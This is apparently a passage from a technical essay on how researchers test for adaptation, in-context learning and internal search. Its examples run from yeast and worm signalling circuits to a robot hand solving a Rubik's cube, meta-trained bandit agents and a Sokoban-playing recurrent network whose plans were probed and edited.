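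The same calculation shows that a disturbance is more informative after a quiet period. In regular use, the least-squares estimator and the Bayesian filter in the earlier example both move 5% of the way toward a surprising measurement, so the tester can't tell from the response which is running. After 100 quiet steps, the least-squares estimator moves 90% of the way and the Bayesian filter moves 14%. A single measurement is then enough to distinguish them if the tester can infer each change in the estimate from the commands to within 10% of the gap between the previous estimate and the measurement.

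Designing the best input requires knowing roughly what the system is, which is what the test is meant to reveal. In practice, the tester starts with rough models, runs a short test, refits the models and designs the next test. Gustavsson and colleagues describe the same problem for engineers who want accurate estimates of a plant, and suggest a rule of thumb for when the output must stay within limits. The engineer first uses feedback to make the output as steady as possible, then adds a random test signal until the output varies as much as the limits allow. In their examples, experiments without feedback were not necessarily more accurate for the same variation in output. A drone that must stay close to its target height can therefore remain under its own control throughout the test, and the tester can use the remaining margin for load changes and small artificial gusts.

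## How biologists told two adapting circuits apart

Cell biologists face much the same problem as the drone's tester. They can stimulate a cell and measure its response, but the chain of molecules in between is hard to observe. For one common type of response, they narrowed the possible mechanisms to two, found inputs to which the two should respond differently, and tried those inputs on living yeast and worms.

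In biology, a system adapts when its response to a lasting stimulus returns toward its earlier level. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in straight runs broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of a nutrient suddenly rises, the bacterium tumbles less. Although the nutrient is still there, its tumbling then returns to the usual rate, so it can respond to the next change. This kind of adaptation requires some memory of the stimulus but not a learning procedure.

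### Two circuits that pass a step test

In a negative feedback loop, the output drives a substance that suppresses the output. In an incoherent feed-forward loop, the input drives the suppressing substance directly. This loop is called "incoherent" because the input promotes the output by one path and, after a delay, opposes it by another.

Let $u$ be the input, $y$ the output and $m$ the amount of the suppressing substance, with a dot for a rate of change. A simple feed-forward circuit is

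$$\dot m = 0.1\,(u - m), \qquad \dot y = u - my,$$

and a simple feedback circuit is

$$\dot m = 0.1\,(y - 1), \qquad \dot y = u\,e^{-m} - y.$$

The feed-forward equations describe a version of a circuit often called the "sniffer", which *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) analyzes. The feedback equations follow a model in *Accurate encoding and decoding by single cells* (2015).

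Both circuits settle at $y = 1$ for any constant positive input. In the feed-forward circuit, $m$ approaches $u$, after which production balances removal only at $y = 1$. In the feedback circuit, $m$ keeps changing until $y = 1$. When the input jumps from 1 to 2, the output peaks at about 1.7 in the feed-forward circuit and 1.8 in the feedback circuit, both after about two units of time. By time 50, both outputs are within 1% of their starting values.

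*Cellular Decision Making and Signal Adaptation Via Incoherent Feedforward and Negative Feedback* (2026) compares models of the two circuits, and in these models the feed-forward circuit responds and recovers faster than the feedback circuit. Speed doesn't reliably identify the circuit in a real cell, though, because a biologist who doesn't know the reaction rates can't tell a slow feed-forward circuit from a fast feedback circuit.

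A step test can still exclude other mechanisms. In *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, Sontag (2025) gives a theorem about circuits in which every path from input to output has the same net effect, either promoting or suppressing. If such a circuit starts at a steady state and its input only rises, its output can move in only one direction. An output that rises and then falls therefore requires negative feedback, an incoherent feed-forward loop, or both.

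The theorem showed a mistake in a proposed network for the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. As experimenters removed oxygen over three days, a regulating protein became steadily more active, but the activity of one of the genes it controls changed direction. The proposed network had neither kind of loop, so it could not have produced this response.

Not every negative feedback loop is enough, either. Sontag describes artificial gene circuits with known wiring in which a protein directly represses its own production. Even with strong repression, quadrupling the input roughly doubles the steady output, because this feedback has no separate memory that can keep growing until the output returns to normal.

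### Period skipping and recovery times

Rahi, Larsch and colleagues (2017), in *Oscillatory stimuli differentiate adapting circuit topologies*, proposed switching the stimulus on and off at regular intervals. They described two signatures that feedback loops can show and feed-forward loops cannot. One is period skipping, in which the response repeats less often than the stimulus, for example once every two pulses.

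A toy model shows how skipping can arise. Suppose a circuit responds to a pulse only if its memory $m$ is below 0.5, and $m$ halves between pulses. In the feedback version, each response adds 1 to $m$. In the feed-forward version, each pulse adds 1, whether or not the circuit responds.

| Pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback: $m$ before the pulse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
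| Feedback: response | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feed-forward: $m$ before the pulse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Feed-forward: response | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The feedback circuit alternates because its memory fades during each missed response. The feed-forward circuit's memory keeps growing during the missed responses, so the circuit stops responding. If the pulses are far enough apart for $m$ to fall to a tenth between them, both circuits respond to every pulse.

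One can prove that the feed-forward circuit in the equations above never skips indefinitely. The proof compares the circuit's state at any moment with its state one input period later. The input is the same at both moments, so the difference in $m$ shrinks exponentially to zero. Once $m$ repeats with the input, the difference in $y$ dies away too. In the feedback circuit, $m$ depends on $y$, so the first step of the argument fails. Sontag, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, sketches a proof for longer feed-forward chains. That proof assumes that every substance decays, that amounts stay bounded, and that no substance has an unlimited effect on another.

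The other signature is what Rahi and colleagues call refractory-period stabilization. The refractory period is the time a circuit needs after a response before it can respond fully again. They found that in a feedback loop this period can stay nearly the same when each stimulus lasts longer. A plausible reason is that the loop's memory grows only while the output is high, and the output soon falls even if the stimulus continues.

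Period skipping is the better supported of the two signatures. Rahi and colleagues used a mathematical theory to rule it out in feed-forward loops. Their case for refractory-period stabilization depends more on computer tests of model circuits, which could miss a feed-forward circuit with unusual reaction rates.

Rahi and colleagues tried the method on the worm *C. elegans*, which can locate odors over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations. They gave it regular pulses of diacetyl, an attractive odor, and measured calcium in a sensory neuron called AWA. According to Sontag, the response kept pace with the pulses when they came every 39 seconds, but not when they came every 15 seconds. In one neuron pulsed every 20 seconds, the response repeated only about every 200 seconds, or once in ten pulses. A feed-forward loop therefore could not be the only mechanism, and they inferred a negative feedback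 loop involving calcium that would have been difficult to find by other means. In yeast, they used the method to identify the circuit that dominates the timing of cell division.

### Circuits that no input can separate

Later work showed that some pairs of circuits respond alike even to oscillating inputs. *Degeneracy in Negative Feedback (NFBL) and Incoherent Feedforward (IFFL) Loops* (2025) uses minimal models to show that different combinations of parameters can produce the same observable output, which is called degeneracy, both within each type of circuit and between the two types. It also identifies conditions under which the outputs still match for oscillations of any frequency, and extends the result to a fairly large class of other changing inputs.

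Linear circuits give a simple example. Let $y$ now be the output's distance from its baseline, so that adaptation means a return to zero. Take the feed-forward circuit

$$\dot m = 0.25\,(u - m), \qquad \dot y = u - m - y$$

and the feedback circuit

$$\dot m = 0.25\,y, \qquad \dot y = u - m - 1.25\,y.$$

If both start from zero and the input jumps to 1, they go through these values:

| Time | Output of both circuits | $m$, feed-forward | $m$, feedback |
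|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Long run | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the feedback circuit, $m$ always equals its value in the feed-forward circuit minus a quarter of the output. The two circuits are therefore the same linear system in different coordinates, like the estimator and the pair of filters earlier, so their outputs agree for every input, including any series of pulses.

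The proof about period skipping still holds. If a feedback circuit has a feed-forward twin that meets the proof's conditions, the twin cannot skip, so the feedback circuit cannot skip either. A circuit that skips therefore has no such twin, and a biologist who sees skipping can still rule out a feed-forward loop as the whole explanation.

Refractory-period stabilization is a less reliable way to tell feedback circuits from feed-forward ones. Circuits with identical outputs have identical refractory periods, so if a feedback circuit shows stabilization, any feed-forward circuit with the same outputs shows it too. Stabilization therefore distinguishes the two types only if no such pair exists among the circuits the biologist considers plausible, and computer tests of a sample of circuits cannot guarantee that.

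Random fluctuations inside a cell may reveal differences between the two types of circuit that applied inputs do not. *Frequency spectra and the color of cellular noise* reports that the strength of these fluctuations at different frequencies can distinguish the two types whatever the reaction rates, although its formulas assume linear repression. This method is of little use on a deterministic trained network, which has no internal noise to measure.

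### The list of candidates

Seeing period skipping is much more informative than failing to see it. Stable linear systems always end up following the period of their input, as Sontag notes, so a linear feedback loop never skips. A nonlinear loop may skip only at certain frequencies. *Adaptive information processing of network modules to dynamic and spatial stimuli* points out that an adapting circuit's output stays almost flat when the input oscillates very slowly, because the circuit keeps up with the changes, and when it oscillates very fast, because the circuit responds to the average input. A biologist who tests only those extremes will probably see no skipping in either type of circuit.

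The stronger direction of the inference also holds only under certain conditions. From some starting states, positive feedback, in which a substance promotes its own production, can also make a response repeat less often than its stimulus. Sontag's theorem rules this out if the system's variables start low enough, for example all at zero.

Multiplying the whole input by a constant is another useful test, but it separates only some pairs of circuits. The first feedback circuit above responds exactly the same way to a jump from 10 to 20 as to a jump from 1 to 2, if it has settled beforehand, because $m$ makes up for the change of scale. The sniffer, a feed-forward circuit, responds faster to the larger jump. It too becomes insensitive to scale if the suppressing substance slows production instead of speeding up removal, so that $\dot y = u/m - y$. The test can therefore separate the two feed-forward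 circuits from each other, but not the second one from the feedback circuit.

Biologists can also reject a mechanism without settling on a single replacement. De Palo, Facchetti and colleagues, in *Common dynamical features of sensory adaptation in photoreceptors and olfactory sensory neurons*, tested whether these cells adapt by exact integral feedback, in which a running total of the output's deviations from baseline suppresses the response. They gave the cells two pulses of odor or light. The second response was weaker when the pulses were close together but recovered fully after a longer gap. Because the running total never fades, it would keep the second response weak after any gap, unless the output fell below baseline between pulses and canceled the total. The researchers saw no such dip in cells that started in darkness or without odor.

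A feedback loop with a fading memory fits these results better. It also explains why the cells' responses to a lasting stimulus did not return completely to baseline, since a fading memory cannot hold the output there. When the memory fades more slowly, the response returns closer to baseline but takes longer to recover between pulses. Consistent with this, the odor cells adapted almost completely to a lasting stimulus but recovered slowly between pulses, while the light cells adapted less and recovered faster.

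Period skipping could reveal a loop in a trained network too. Suppose a tester fed a repeating series of prepared sensor readings to the walking controller that Liu and colleagues trained. If the controller had no clock and no memory beyond its context, its commands would repeat with the series once the repeating readings filled its context. If the commands kept repeating less often than the readings, something else would have to be carrying information forward. An unrolled network could imitate skipping for as many steps as it has layers, so the tester would have to run the test for longer than that.

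A loop alone would be little evidence of learning. Rahi and colleagues could draw a conclusion about the mechanism because an earlier theorem had narrowed the candidates to two types of circuit, one of which could not skip. A tester who wants to show learning has no such short list of non-learning controllers to rule out.

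## Perturbation tests on trained controllers and agents

Researchers who test trained networks rule out alternatives to internal adaptation one at a time. They interrupt a run, change the environment or the agent's body or memory, and check whether performance drops and recovers.

### Learning with fixed weights

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the usual way of adjusting weights, into one whose weights never changed. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) described how to design such networks. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and signals circulating in loops store what the network learns.

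In *Adaptation from fixed weight dynamic networks*, Feldkamp, Puskorius and Moore (1996) explored whether a recurrent network could adapt after training ended. They defined adaptation as recognizing a change through sensed inputs and adjusting behavior appropriately. A network that switches between stored rules also meets this definition.

Many studies kept supplying the correct output during testing, so a network could do well by following it closely. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019) tested networks without that signal. They trained networks on sine waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20, fixed the weights, and briefly gave each network its error relative to a wave with a new period. The networks kept producing the new wave after the error signal was cut off. Another network received random pushes while it learned to imitate a pendulum of unfamiliar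 mass. It then responded correctly to a regular triangular push, so its learning was not limited to one particular movement.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extended the idea to agents that learn from reward. They trained recurrent networks on many short tasks, froze the weights, and tested the networks on new tasks. In one task, the agent had 100 pulls on two slot machines whose payout probabilities were new in each episode. The agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each machine with the probability that it is the best. Without its reward input, the agent performed at chance, so a fixed schedule of pulls cannot explain its success.

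In another task, the payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted the agent's choices with a simple rule that moves an estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way toward each new reward. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was higher when the probabilities changed quickly. When they applied the same analysis to choices made by a rule with a constant $\alpha$, the analysis recovered that constant. This is good evidence that the agent's learning rate was not constant, although its algorithm did not exactly match the simple rule.

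A third task shows how easily one can infer too much from such tests. The agent chose between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Action $a_1$ led to state $S_2$ 75% of the time and to $S_3$ otherwise, and $a_2$ had the reverse probabilities. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent chose $a_2$, landed in $S_2$, and received a reward. A simple learner would repeat $a_2$, while a planner would switch to $a_1$, which is more likely to lead back to $S_2$. In such cases the agent switched, which neuroscientists conventionally interpret as a sign of planning.

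Wang and colleagues cautioned that other interpretations exist. For example, the odds of moving between states were the same in every episode, so training could have stored the rule "choose $a_1$ after a reward in $S_2$ or no reward in $S_3$, and otherwise choose $a_2$". This rule produces the planner's pattern without a model of the task or any lookahead.

### A robot hand with a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI perturbed a controller in the middle of its task. They trained the controller, a recurrent network, entirely in simulation while an automatic procedure kept widening the range of physical conditions. Ordinary software worked out how to solve the cube, so the network only had to move the fingers to turn a face or flip the cube to bring another face to the top.

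They ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each and measured how long each flip took and how often the hand failed. The first flip was the slowest. The time then fell by about 1.6 seconds and settled at about 4 seconds per flip, and failures were also most common early on. In further trials, they perturbed the system after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways:

- **Memory wiped.** They reset the network's hidden state but left the physics, the hand and the cube as they were. The next flip took longer, and the time then fell again. The jump was much smaller than the slowness of the first flip, and the failure rate stayed close to zero.
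- **Physics resampled.** They drew new values for the randomized physical parameters but kept the hidden state and the positions of the hand and cube. Flip times again jumped and recovered. Failures were more common than after a memory wipe, perhaps because the hand at first acted in ways that suited the old physics.
- **Joint disabled.** They stopped a random joint from moving. The failure rate jumped and then gradually declined.

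Other hands had a joint disabled from the start. These improved over all 50 flips but never matched intact hands. Hands that lost a joint partway through never quite caught up with those disabled from the start.

### Which trials to count

When they averaged flip times, Akkaya and colleagues included only trials that reached 50 flips. Without this restriction, a controller that never adapts could appear to improve. Suppose half of the simulated environments are easy, so that a flip takes 4 seconds and never fails. In the other half, a flip takes 8 seconds and the hand drops the cube on one attempt in ten, which ends the trial. A completely fixed controller would produce these averages:

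| Flip | All trials that complete the flip | Only trials that reach 50 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 10 | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 50 | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

The middle column falls only because the hard environments drop out, though the decline looks like learning. The last column stays flat because it follows the same set of environments throughout. This restriction means that the flip times describe only conditions in which the hand kept hold of the cube for 50 flips.

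Failure rates can't be restricted to trials that reach 50 flips, because those trials contain no failures. In the example, the fixed controller's failure rate falls from 5% on the first flip to 2.8% on the tenth. Drawing new physics at that point would restore the even mix of environments, so the rate would jump back to 5% and then fall again. The spikes and recoveries in the flip times are therefore much better evidence of adaptation than those in the failure rates.

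### What each perturbation excludes

Wiping the memory requires access to the network's state. The other two perturbations affect the network only through its inputs, so a tester who controls the environment needs only black-box access to apply them.

| Perturbation | Access | Rivals it excludes | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped | State | A controller without memory; a better starting position as the whole explanation | A switcher; a controller that uses memory only to smooth its readings |
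| Physics resampled | Black-box | A single robust rule; a schedule that speeds up with each flip | A switcher |
| Joint disabled | Black-box | A single robust rule, if flip times recover afterward | A switcher with a rule that suits the damaged hand |

Each trial begins with the cube in a random pose. After one flip, the cube sits better in the hand, so later flips might be faster even if the network has learned nothing. A memory wipe leaves the cube where it is but made flips slower, so position does not explain the whole gain. Flips after the wipe were still faster than the first flip, which Akkaya and colleagues attribute to the cube's better position. The gain of 1.6 seconds therefore seems to come partly from memory and partly from position.

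A wipe can also disrupt a controller that needs its recent readings but learns nothing from them. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of systems that a fixed weighted sum of recent readings can stabilize, but that no single linear rule using only the present reading can. The hand's controller acts every 0.08 seconds, so a record of ten readings would refill in under a second. A slowdown that lasts for several flips would need another explanation.

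With state access, a tester could also replace the memory instead of wiping it. After the tenth flip, the tester would swap in the hidden state from another run at the same stage. If flips became slower only when the other run had different physics, the memory must contain information about the physics. This would be a cleaner test than a wipe, because a blank memory in the middle of a task may have been rare in training.

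Resampling the physics excludes a single robust rule because the new values come from the same ranges as the old. The task is as hard on average as before, so a fixed rule should take just as long, apart from a brief slip when the change occurs. Disabling a joint, however, makes the task harder and would slow any controller, so only the recovery is informative about adaptation.

None of the three perturbations excludes a switcher. A wipe could return it to a default rule, and new physics or a disabled joint could make its present rule unsuitable. In each case it would do badly until it found a better one. One might expect a switcher to improve suddenly, whereas the hand's flip times fell gradually. But averages over thousands of trials hide sudden changes. Suppose each trial starts at 5.6 seconds per flip and has a 10% chance after each flip of dropping permanently to 4 seconds. The average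 time for flip $n$ is then

$$4 + 1.6 \times 0.9^{\,n-1},$$

a smooth curve, even though no single trial improves smoothly. The times from individual trials would help to separate the two explanations, as would the tests outside the training range described earlier.

Akkaya and colleagues suggest two reasons why hands that lost a joint partway through never caught up. The network may have become less adjustable after settling on one set of conditions, or it may have had less experience with the damage. The choice of trials could also contribute, because hands with a disabled joint from the start had to complete ten more flips with it, so more of the worst cases would have been excluded from their average.

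The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several moves, but the researchers took no measurements, so we cannot tell whether it adapted or was merely robust.

### Reading the hand's memory

With white-box access, Akkaya and colleagues trained small networks to predict from the controller's hidden state whether a physical parameter, such as the cube's size or mass, was above or below its average. At the start of a run, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Within seconds, it rose to more than 80% for some parameters, including cube size, but stayed between 50% and 60% for cube mass.

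They suggest that mass matters less for this task. A second controller, which reoriented a plain block by tossing it, stored more information about mass. For controllers of this type, accuracy on cube size also rose with the variety of training conditions, from 68% with the least varied training to 83% with the most varied.

The perturbations showed that the memory affects performance, and decoding showed that it contains information about the size of the cube. When a predictor used the memory to place the size in one of eight equal ranges, its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds. This timing fits the behavior, since the first flip takes roughly that long.

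This information could still come from a switcher with one rule for small cubes and another for large, since finding out which rule is active would give a tester one bit. The evidence for a continuous estimate would be stronger if the decoded size followed the true size within each half of the range. Even then, the network might not use the information that the predictor extracts, as with the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio.

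### Meta-trained agents and the best possible learner

Meta-training means training a network on many tasks from one family so that it becomes quick at learning new ones. For some families, mathematicians know the best possible learner exactly. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next flip is

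$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

so after heads, tails, heads it is 3/5. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with such learners on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, each lasting 20 steps.

The two were almost impossible to tell apart by their behavior. The researchers compared predicted probabilities directly on the prediction tasks, but compared only rewards on the slot machines because several strategies can be equally good there.

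A small lookup table would behave the same way. Up to 20 coin flips can produce only 231 combinations of head and tail counts, so a machine could count the heads and tails and look up its prediction without calculating a probability.

Mikulik and colleagues therefore also compared internal structure by testing whether each machine could simulate the other. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map from N's states to M's states that stays correct after every input and preserves every output. For each pair, they trained a separate network to find the best approximate map, then measured its errors in states and outputs.

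The Bayes-optimal learner simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal learner accurately. The researchers attribute this to the networks storing more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they lead to the same state in the Bayes-optimal learner, but they can lead to two different states in a network. No map from the learner's states to the network's states can send that one state to both.

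This makes the structural result weaker than the paper's title suggests. A machine that kept a complete log of the coin flips and recalculated its prediction from it each time would give the same one-way result, because each log maps to its counts. The comparison does not show whether a network updates a summary or recalculates from a full record.

On the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks matched those of the Bayes-optimal learner about as well as the trained networks' states did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends each history of inputs to a different state, and so records the history without having learned anything. Matching states are therefore evidence of similar computation only if the outputs also match. The same effect could help a predictor infer the cube's size from the robot hand's memory, so an untrained network would be a useful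 control there too.

Later work found differences in behavior that a comparison of rewards would miss. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers that receive a record of slot-machine pulls and choose the next one, with frozen weights. In theory, given ideal training, such a model should behave like Thompson sampling. The researchers derived two conditions that any model of this kind must meet:

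1. **Order should not matter.** If the payout probabilities are fixed, two records with the same pulls and payouts in a different order carry the same information. The model should choose each machine with the same probability after either.
2. **Expected changes should be zero.** Suppose the model gives a machine a 60% chance of being its next choice. If it generates many possible continuations of the record and chooses again after each, the average should still be 60%. A higher average would mean that it should have favored the machine more from the start.

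The first test requires only black-box access, because the record is part of the input. Shuffling random records at random produces differences that cancel on average, so the tester has to reorder them systematically, for instance by moving the largest payouts to the end. For the second test, the researchers built versions of the model that predict payouts as well as choices.

The models consistently failed both tests, even when their rewards closely tracked those of Thompson sampling. The failures persisted under a design that forced the model to ignore order. These results are evidence against exact Bayesian behavior, but not against learning. A learner that gives more weight to recent payouts would fail the first test, as would an exact Bayesian learner that expected the payout probabilities to drift.

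### Later tests on robots

Liu and colleagues did the reverse of the memory wipe, resetting the robot after a fall but keeping the walking controller's memory, so a better starting position cannot explain the gain from practice on the robot without ankle motors. They also doubled the range of physical variation used in training. More practice helped all four types of robot stay upright longer, which a small set of stored rules would not readily explain.

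One demonstration with a real robot is less convincing. The researchers locked the wheels of a rolling robot, and it began to walk, then went back to rolling when they unlocked them. Training had included robots with and without wheels, so the controller may have switched between two gaits it already had. Its response to a locked knee is harder to explain this way, because training had included no three-legged robots. The robot shifted its weight and was walking on three legs within two to three seconds.

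The network's average internal activity was similar for four humanoid robots at first but formed separate clusters by five seconds. This shows that the controller came to distinguish the four bodies, which a switcher would also have to do.

Not all modern robot policies adapt in this way. *RoboAda* reports that one frozen policy succeeded 95% of the time under normal physics but only 33% of the time when the physics changed in ways it could not observe. Adding a correcting program outside the policy raised success under these changes to about 70%, compared with about 52% for the best of seven other methods.

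A tester who wants to repeat the memory wipe must first find out where the robot stores its experience. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) distinguishes three places: a hidden state (a single list of numbers that summarizes recent history), a context window that holds the history itself, and temporary weights that change during use and disappear afterward. If the experience is stored in temporary weights, resetting the hidden state would leave it intact, and the tester might wrongly conclude that memory played no part.

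Temporary weights can also be frozen during a test, which the robot hand did not allow. In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) built networks in which some weights change during use, controlled by a signal the network generates. The networks had to learn a hidden ranking of eight items from feedback on neighboring pairs. The researchers then froze the changeable weights and tested the networks on pairs of items that had never appeared together. Freezing preserves what a network has learned but prevents further learning, so its answers must depend on the earlier feedback. With a transformer, a tester could do something similar by restoring the same context before every question.

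### Known algorithms and unfamiliar ones

Some recent studies look for the learning procedure inside transformers that learn from reward in their context. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, derived weights that make a simplified transformer carry out known reinforcement learning algorithms. They then trained transformers to imitate such an algorithm on small random tasks, and the trained weights had the derived structure. This match is much stronger evidence than a recovery curve, but testing for it requires white-box access and a candidate algorithm.

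Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a transformer whose training did not prescribe an algorithm. The transformer received a record of another agent's exploration of a maze and had to head for the reward from a new starting point. In a five-by-five grid, it usually needed only one encounter with the reward in the record to do this. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. The shortcuts often passed through places that were not in the record.

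Fang and Rajan examined the network and found that the transformer did part of the computation while reading the record, stored intermediate results alongside the memories, and retrieved them when it had to choose. From outside, this looks like planning with a map, but it is neither standard planning nor the standard alternative, in which an agent gradually learns the value of each action. A tester who considered only those two methods would have misidentified how the transformer chose.

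## Extra thinking time as a test for internal search

A tester can also look for search by giving a model extra time to compute before it must act. A model that searches can use that time to consider more candidates, so it should do better, while a lookup table gives the same answer.

Suppose a model generates candidate plans one at a time and can check whether a plan works. If each candidate works with probability $p$, the chance of success after $n$ candidates is $1-(1-p)^n$. Doubling the time has these effects:

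| Chance that one candidate works | Success with 5 candidates | Success with 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Extra time should therefore help most on problems that are hard but still solvable for the model. This test compares the same model on the same problem with different amounts of thinking time, so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs are hard, as they would when comparing easy inputs with hard ones.

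### A box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban using only rewards, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and carries over from one move to the next.

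Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues asked what one should then say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to define planning by behavior instead. They used three criteria:

1. **Generalization.** The network solved 99% of new levels of the kind used in training, while the best rival design failed four times as often. Training levels had four boxes. With seven, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version.
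2. **Data efficiency.** After training on only 10,000 levels, the network did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. For the smaller version the gap was 33.5%.
3. **Use of extra time.** The researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, gained nothing.

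Meeting the first two criteria is weak evidence of search in particular, because a network that had learned a good general rule, like the winning rule for Nim, could meet both. The third is more specific, although the result depends on the choice of levels. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a small network of the same type, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. This excludes most levels that need only one step's computation, which makes a gain from waiting easier to see.

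### Which levels gain from waiting

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the same design and examined the gain more closely. Six steps of waiting raised success on medium levels by 4.7%. The board doesn't change during the wait, so any change in the agent's moves must come from its hidden state.

The levels that needed waiting tended to have longer optimal solutions, as the search hypothesis predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues also solved the levels with A\*, a standard search program that keeps a list of partial solutions and repeatedly extends the most promising one. If the network worked like A\*, it should need more waiting on levels where A\* extends more partial solutions, but they found no clear relation between the two. This is evidence against the network searching like A\*, but not against it searching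 with a different way of judging which partial solutions are promising.

Success fell slightly when the wait exceeded 16 steps. The network solved one level after waits of up to 16 steps but failed it after 32 or more. A program that keeps the best plan it has found so far would not get worse as it ran longer. Explicit search can also make use of far more time. Guez and colleagues found that a larger version of their network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours.

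Taufeeque and colleagues found that much of the gain came from avoiding premature irreversible moves. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without the wait. In one such level, it moved a box into the path that another box needed. After waiting six steps, it moved the boxes in an order that kept the path clear.

The agent also takes extra time without being made to. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when mistakes can do the most damage. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also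 retrained the network with a "stand still" action that carried only a small penalty, and the agent then stood still instead of making many of its circles.

A tester can observe this pacing from outside. It suggests that training rewarded the network for delaying until some internal process had advanced, but it doesn't show what that process is.

### Inside the Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used white-box access to look for plans. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the hidden state as input than with the board alone. The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes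 to targets. These routes became more accurate while the agent waited.

To test whether the network uses these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the hidden state so that it marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. When they changed the third layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

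Another set of 200 levels connects the agent's plans with the benefit of waiting. Each level has a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. If the agent starts by pushing the first box onto its target, it blocks the corridor. The agent solved the vast majority of these levels when it waited before acting, but none when it didn't. Bush and colleagues also got the agent to solve levels without waiting by writing a small part of the right plan into its hidden state.

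The agent solved more ordinary medium and hard levels when it could wait for up to five steps. Its ability to benefit from this extra time appeared during training at about the same time as its plans.

The two teams interpreted similar evidence differently. Bush and colleagues thought the way the routes grew resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that the network forms and uses plans, but they used "search" in a narrow sense that requires comparing alternatives. In 2024, they had not found several plans present at once or a value attached to each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

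A later paper from the same group changed this conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights:

1. The network marks possible moves next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
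4. Where paths disagree about which way to push a box, the marks for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes remained. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on 10 × 10 levels.

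They concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. This seems fair even under the narrow sense of "search", since the network generates alternatives and picks one through competition. But the comparison is unusual because the marks don't record path length. Shorter paths usually win because their two ends meet sooner.

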